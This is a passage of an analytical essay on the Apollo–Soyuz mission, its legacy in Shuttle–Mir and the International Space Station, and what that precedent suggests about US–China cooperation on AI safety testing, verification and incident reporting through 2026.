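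Joint crewed flight resumed in stages. In July 1991, according to AmericaSpace's *'Houston, Atlantis, We Have Capture'* (2015), President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev agreed that a cosmonaut would fly on the Shuttle and an astronaut would spend several months on Mir, the Soviet space station. The Soviet Union did not collapse until that December, so its collapse cannot fully explain the revival, but it did greatly enlarge the plan. Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed a broader space agreement in June 1992. In December 1993, the two governments agreed on up to ten Shuttle flights to Mir, and NASA agreed to pay Russia $100 million a year for four years. That same month, the United States and its partners invited Russia to join them in building the International Space Station.

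A Shuttle approached Mir in February 1995, and another docked there that June, twenty years after Apollo docked with Soyuz. The first parts of the International Space Station reached orbit in 1998, and crews have lived on it continuously since November 2000.

### What became of the docking system

The docking design remained in use, in modified form, for decades after the mission. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the mechanism that joined the American Shuttle to Mir was an improved variant of the Apollo–Soyuz design. Soviet engineers had developed this version, APAS-89, for their own shuttle, Buran. A closely related version, APAS-95, later joined the American Shuttle to the International Space Station.

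Later docking mechanisms descended from the Soviet version of the original design. The American version ended with Apollo, and when NASA needed an androgynous mechanism in the 1990s, it bought a Russian one. The Soviets had kept the design because they had a use for it, not to prepare for another joint mission.

China's Shenzhou spacecraft also dock with a ring and petals, and writers on spaceflight often describe their mechanism as a descendant of APAS. This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. The two mechanisms look alike, and China bought spacecraft technology from Russia in the 1990s, but neither fact shows how much Chinese engineers copied and how much they worked out for themselves. Even if the mechanisms share an ancestor, their parts might not fit together, and Swope treats the ability of American and Chinese craft to dock as still to be confirmed.

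### Did Apollo–Soyuz pave the way for the station?

Many people say the flight led to later cooperation, often in the same words. Swope writes that the work on compatible docking "paved the way" for the joint operation of the station. Anatoly Antonov, then Russia's ambassador in Washington, used the phrase in 2020 in Smithsonian magazine's *With the Apollo-Soyuz Handshake in Space, the Cold War Thawed a Little*. NASA uses it too, though only of "future international partnerships" in general. By contrast, a 2015 article in The Moscow Times calls the flight "a one-off" that showed what was possible, after which the two programmes worked separately until the Soviet Union fell.

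Later cooperation drew on the project's docking mechanism, its joint working groups, which the 1987 agreement revived, and some of the same people. NASA's *International Space Station Phase 1 Program Joint Final Report* records that Stafford led the American half of a commission on the safety of the Shuttle–Mir flights, alongside a Russian group under Vladimir Utkin. Vance Brand, who flew with Stafford in 1975, made a smaller claim for the mission. He told an interviewer in 2000 that the crews had been "sort of an example" to their countries, according to Astronomy's *Apollo-Soyuz mission* (2020).

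*U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001) describes the aims beyond the space programme itself that led the United States to want Russia in the station. Washington feared that unpaid Russian rocket engineers would sell their skills to hostile governments, and it wanted to give them civilian work. It also wanted Russia to have a reason to obey the rules against spreading missile technology. It hoped to put hard currency into the Russian economy, build ties with the leaders of the country's aerospace industry, show support for Yeltsin and help Russia keep one of the emblems of a great power. NASA expected to spend nearly $650 million on Russian goods and services between 1994 and 1997. Leon Fuerth, one of the officials behind the invitation, described the aim as a "partnership among equals, one of whom was in trouble".

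NASA also needed more support in Congress for its space station. In June 1993, the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 against cancelling it. A year later, after Russia had joined the project, the station survived by more than a hundred votes. Russia also had more experience running space stations than the United States, having done so almost continuously since the 1970s.

These motives arose from the Soviet collapse and NASA's troubles at home, and they would probably have led to an invitation even if Apollo and Soyuz had never met. The earlier mission made the work easier once the governments had decided on it, because engineers had a docking design to start from and colleagues who had done something similar. Saying that the mission "paved the way" is fair for the engineering, but it overstates the mission's role in a political decision made eighteen years later under very different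 conditions.

The station also made the Americans depend on Russia in a way that Apollo–Soyuz had not. In 1975 each country could have flown its own half of the mission without the other, and either could stop cooperating afterwards with little loss. The station's partners put Russian parts on the project's critical path, so the Americans could not finish on time without them. In 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment treated this as a serious risk and reported fears that a conflict between Russia and another country might lead one side to withdraw.

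Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a conflict of that kind, and the partnership survived it. The most likely reason is the dependence that had worried people in 1995. The Russian segment does much to keep the station in orbit and the American side supplies much of the electricity, so neither country can easily run the station alone. The two countries had no such practical need for the 1977 agreement when Washington wanted to punish Moscow over Poland.

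NASA and the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, still fly astronauts on Soyuz and cosmonauts on American spacecraft under an agreement they renew for short periods. Dana Weigel, who runs NASA's International Space Station programme, said in August 2026 that the agencies usually arrange these seats twelve to eighteen months ahead, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik's Chinese-language report *美航空航天局计划将与俄航天集团的交叉飞行协议延长一年至一年半* (2026). The agencies extended the agreement again in November. NASA said this was to keep the station operating safely, according to *«Роскосмос» и NASA продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. Roscosmos head Dmitry Bakanov had said in July that the exchanges would continue until the station retires.

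## How much of the precedent carries over to AI safety between the United States and China?

Most people who want to repeat Apollo–Soyuz with China want to repeat it in space. Swope proposes that the two countries confirm that American craft can dock with Chinese ones, including China's space station, and agree on rescue procedures before both have people on the Moon. He would limit the project to technology and operating skills that China already has. Roger Cochetti, a former satellite executive and US official, cares more about the symbolism. In *Another Cold War, another space race* (The Hill, 2023), he argues that a joint flight would show the world that confrontation need not lead to unrestrained war. He thinks space suits this purpose better than climate change, which touches too many economic and political interests. The Wolf Amendment, which Congress has attached to NASA's funding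 since 2011, is an obstacle to both proposals because it restricts the agency's work with China. Cochetti wants the flight despite the amendment but does not explain how to get round it.

### From space to AI

Few writers appear to have applied the mission directly to AI, in either Chinese or English. The clearest example is *From Russia With Love*, by the economist Stephen Roach (2026), which connects the 1975 docking to the International Space Station, and the station to joint American and Chinese work on AI, quantum computing and nuclear fusion. In his view, the station lasted because neither partner could run it alone and either would have lost too much by leaving. He wants to build the same dependence into US–China science through joint laboratories, shared data and a stronger version of the two countries' 1979 science agreement, whose latest renewal leaves out AI.

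Roach overstates the continuity between Apollo–Soyuz and the space station. The space agreement lapsed in 1982, and Russia became a partner in the station as a result of the Soviet collapse, so the station, rather than Apollo–Soyuz, showed the durability he admires. AI lacks the dependence that kept the station's partners together. American and Chinese companies can each build frontier models, the most capable of their time, without a partner in the other country, and Washington has used export controls to limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. The two governments would have to create that dependence deliberately, although both see it as a weakness. Roach is also writing about science in general and does not say what a joint project on AI safety would do.

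Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, go much further, though they don't mention the mission. They argue that because models can be copied at almost no cost, a leader that shared its best model would end the race at once, but neither country would trust the other to share its best. They therefore propose merging a leading American company and a leading Chinese one into a single laboratory, which would be better than any other in the world. It would train one base model, adapt it separately for each country and split the computing power for running it roughly in half. This is nearly the opposite of Apollo–Soyuz, because the countries would share the kind of technology that the engineers of the 1970s kept separate.

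People who study cooperation on AI safety usually choose precedents other than Apollo–Soyuz. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Daniel Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, points to laboratories in the United States and the former Soviet Union that worked together on reactor safety and on guarding nuclear material. Anthony De Luca-Baratta, in The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?*, prefers another product of détente, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which the two superpowers founded in 1972. He wants a similar institute for AI safety and notes that spying never became a major problem at the 1972 institute because it did no secret research. ZNetwork's *The AI Race and the Space Race* compares China's recent proposals for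 global AI cooperation to Kennedy's offers of a joint Moon flight, with the United States now receiving the offers.

The closest nuclear parallel in safety hardware is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. More complex safety technology is harder to share. According to Hatz's summary of a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding, sharing it takes close technical work and a good deal of trust, because each side risks exposing secrets. Apollo–Soyuz falls between these two cases. A few drawings could describe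 the docking ring, but making the flight safe took three years of meetings and an explanation of why a Soyuz crew had died.

### What would take the place of the docking ring?

The docking ring let each country keep most of its spacecraft's design private. The closest equivalent in AI would be agreed methods for testing models, checking claims about them and reporting accidents. Companies would keep their training methods and their models' weights private. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone would need them to copy the model.

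Bucknall and colleagues write that, for incident reports, the two countries would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be before anyone has to report it, and who tells whom what. For testing, each country could run the same software on its own models at home. An international network of government AI safety institutes has already tried this with test platforms from Britain and Singapore. Verification means checking a claim the other side has made, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. An investigator might try to discover what data a model learned from, whereas a verifier checks a claim that a particular model was trained on a particular dataset. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

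Matching safety tests are only partly comparable to matching docking rings. Apollo and Soyuz could not dock unless their rings matched, but the safety of an American model does not depend on which tests China uses on its own models. Matching tests would therefore do little more than let the two governments compare results.

Bucknall and colleagues list four ways in which cooperation with a rival on AI safety could go wrong, and the same list can be used to assess Apollo–Soyuz. One is that the joint work makes the technology more dangerous no matter who has it. A better docking ring did not improve anyone's missiles, but some AI safety methods do make models more capable. An example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers.

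Cooperation might also help the rival catch up. Critics of the mission feared this in 1975, though there was little evidence for it then and there has been little since. In AI, the sensitive knowledge includes techniques for getting a model's best performance. Testers need these techniques to find dangerous abilities, but developers can also use them to improve their products. For instance, telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their systems.

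A third risk is that cooperation on one subject exposes secrets about another. The Soviets built a separate test site for the joint mission to keep the Americans away from their usual ones. A team estimating how much damage an AI system could do to a country's computer networks would need to know those networks in detail, and few governments would show them to a rival.

Finally, a partner might use the project to do harm. This was hardly a risk in 1975, because a saboteur would have endangered his own country's crew. In AI, a partner could hide a flaw in shared software, or in a verification tool so that it could later cheat undetected. One proposal is to develop such tools in the open and pay outsiders to find the flaws.

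AI is the harder case on all four counts, but the risk varies with the kind of work. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols, meaning written procedures and best practices, the easiest areas for rivals. Verification can be limited to claims that both sides already know about, so it need not teach the rival anything new about building models. Protocols mostly record existing practice, and rivals can agree on them without giving each other access to their models. Joint evaluations, however, may require that access, and a partner could divert shared computing power to other purposes.

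Their ranking has limits. Mathematical methods for proving that a system meets a specification are still, in their words, "severely underdeveloped" for language models, and inspectors who came to count chips in a data centre would also see how its owners guard it. Countries can also use standards to favour their own industries. More importantly, the ranking covers risks and leaves the benefits to later research. Protocols may be safe partly because each side learns so little from them. Swope's docking plan raises the same doubt because it is limited to what China can already do, although a working rescue system would be useful even if nobody learned anything from building it.

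### Where the conditions differ

An official joint project is harder to set up for AI safety than it was for spaceflight in 1972, but unofficial work is easier. NASA and the Soviet space industry belonged to their governments, so Nixon and Kosygin could commit both by signing an agreement. Private companies build most frontier models, and neither government can offer access to a model as easily as NASA could offer an Apollo. Governments still have some control over these companies. China requires developers to register and test many models, as Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment describes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, and the American and British safety institutes jointly tested an OpenAI model before its release in 2024. Private ownership also allows contact that the Soviet system did not. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China became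 the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author.

The flight also had a date and fixed hardware. Max Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, contrasts the clear milestones of the space race, such as reaching orbit or the Moon, with AI development, which is continuous and has no agreed end. A test that catches dangerous behaviour in this year's models may miss it in next year's, and AI safety has no final event like the handshake between the crews. The satellite rescue service Cospas–Sarsat offers a partial answer, because it had no final event either and its partners kept it running and renewed their agreement. Bucknall and colleagues suggest writing protocols in terms of the results to achieve, which would let developers change their methods as models change. But a continuing service lacks the deadline that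 a launch date provided. Paine proposed a specific mission in 1970 because he feared that general discussions would lead nowhere.

The most serious difference is probably that AI safety research can be dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. A docking ring is a safety device with no obvious military use. In AI, Sheehan sees "a fine line" between working out how to test for an ability and working out how to build it. He would weigh a technique's safety benefits against the capability it adds. If it would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he would want even adversaries to adopt it. Where direct technical exchange looks too risky, he would have the two sides discuss broad approaches to testing. The percentages are only an illustration, and two governments could easily disagree about the balance for a real technique.

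Spaceflight was also tied to weapons. The rocket that launched Soyuz descended from an intercontinental missile, and the Americans shared their launch locks even though these went inside nuclear warheads. In both cases, the engineers found knowledge they could separate from a military technology. AI researchers need to do the same, and incident reports or checks on computing power are better candidates than tests of whether a model can design a pathogen.

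The size of the technical lead matters too, though it is hard to say in which direction. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union each had a recent success in space to be proud of. In AI, Sheehan thinks the United States may be ahead for now in developing tests and safeguards, but he calls that lead far from guaranteed because Chinese researchers have been very inventive with much less computing power. A country with a short lead has good reason to guard it, and Hatz cites modelling work suggesting that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. But a secret is less worth keeping if a rival will soon work it out anyway. Sheehan adds that future advances in testing may well come from China, in which case the Americans would want an exchange already in place.

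Apollo–Soyuz was a television event, and Cochetti counts its visibility as an advantage, but visibility can also attract opponents at home. From 1994, American and Chinese nuclear laboratories held small exchanges on guarding nuclear material and monitoring the test ban, topics both governments had approved in advance. In 1999 a report from a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox alleged that the exchanges had helped China steal weapons secrets. The programme ended, and critics later discredited many of the report's central claims.

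That episode is a fairly weak argument for keeping a low profile, though it is usually cited as one. The exchanges were already obscure, which may have left them with few defenders when the accusation came. Proxmire publicly attacked Apollo–Soyuz for most of a year, and it still flew on schedule. Governments could reasonably announce a project and its scope while keeping the technical meetings private, as NASA and the Soviets mostly did.

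### Doing without a joint project

Sheehan proposes a different approach, "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and any binding agreements would be a bonus. The two would exchange information about new threats and good practice through official talks and, on less sensitive matters, through meetings of private experts. The United States has more experience with technical research on frontier safety and China has more with regulating AI, and he thinks the Americans could learn from parts of China's system without copying its censorship.

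Sheehan's proposal keeps a good deal of Apollo–Soyuz. In the 1970s each country also did most of the work at home, on its own hardware and under its own control. But the proposal leaves out the docking, which gave the two sides their reason to tell the truth. NASA had a strong claim to know why Soyuz 11 had failed because its astronauts were going to board a Soyuz. A Chinese official who asks about an accident at an American laboratory has no such claim. Sheehan replies that trust is unnecessary, because a long conversation often makes it clear whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk and worked on safeguards. That seems right, but such a conversation is a better test of what officials understand than of what their companies do. Even with a joint flight ahead, the Soviets described the failure of Soyuz 15 in flattering terms.

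The parallel approach, however, would probably survive a quarrel better than a joint project. When Washington suspended planning for a second joint flight in 1978, the project stopped. If the two governments broke off AI talks, each would still have its own reasons to test its models. Sheehan also warns against bargaining, such as a Chinese offer of more safety work in exchange for looser American controls on chips, because he thinks half-hearted work done as a concession would fail. Swope, by contrast, suggests that cooperation on astronaut safety might help to secure a trade deal. The docking mechanism used in 1975 passed its tests despite the mixed motives behind it, but safety research on a changing technology depends more on whether the people doing it want to find problems.

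### What the two governments have done

Officials from the two countries held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sheehan reports that after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, the governments agreed to set up a new dialogue. When Xi visited Washington in September, they announced the dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

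The two official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly the same, but the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese text keeps "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to report. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that both questions were still unanswered and that nobody had said who would staff the channel. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Bucknall and colleagues say an incident standard has to settle these points.

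On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to include exchanges of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging general practices would count as sharing a protocol, one of the safer areas. It would be riskier for the experts to compare how they draw out a model's most dangerous abilities. China's public summary of the plans did not mention testing. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cost the United States its lead. Xiao Qian, writing that month for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, observed that both governments were taking AI safety more seriously while trusting each other less.

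In the same speech, Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a regional summit on 18 and 19 November, would advance the new dialogue. The day before the summit, EconoTimes reported that the next exchange was due that month but that the governments had not announced a separate date for it. The presidents were to meet a fourth time in Miami, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

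In the 1970s, the engineers had working groups well before their leaders committed to a flight. In 2026 the order was nearly reversed. The leaders committed first, and the public statements before Shenzhen named no technical groups to carry out the commitment. Technical groups may be easier to add than political backing, which the engineers of 1970 could not supply themselves. But Low insisted on having the principles of organisation and schedule in writing before the 1972 summit.
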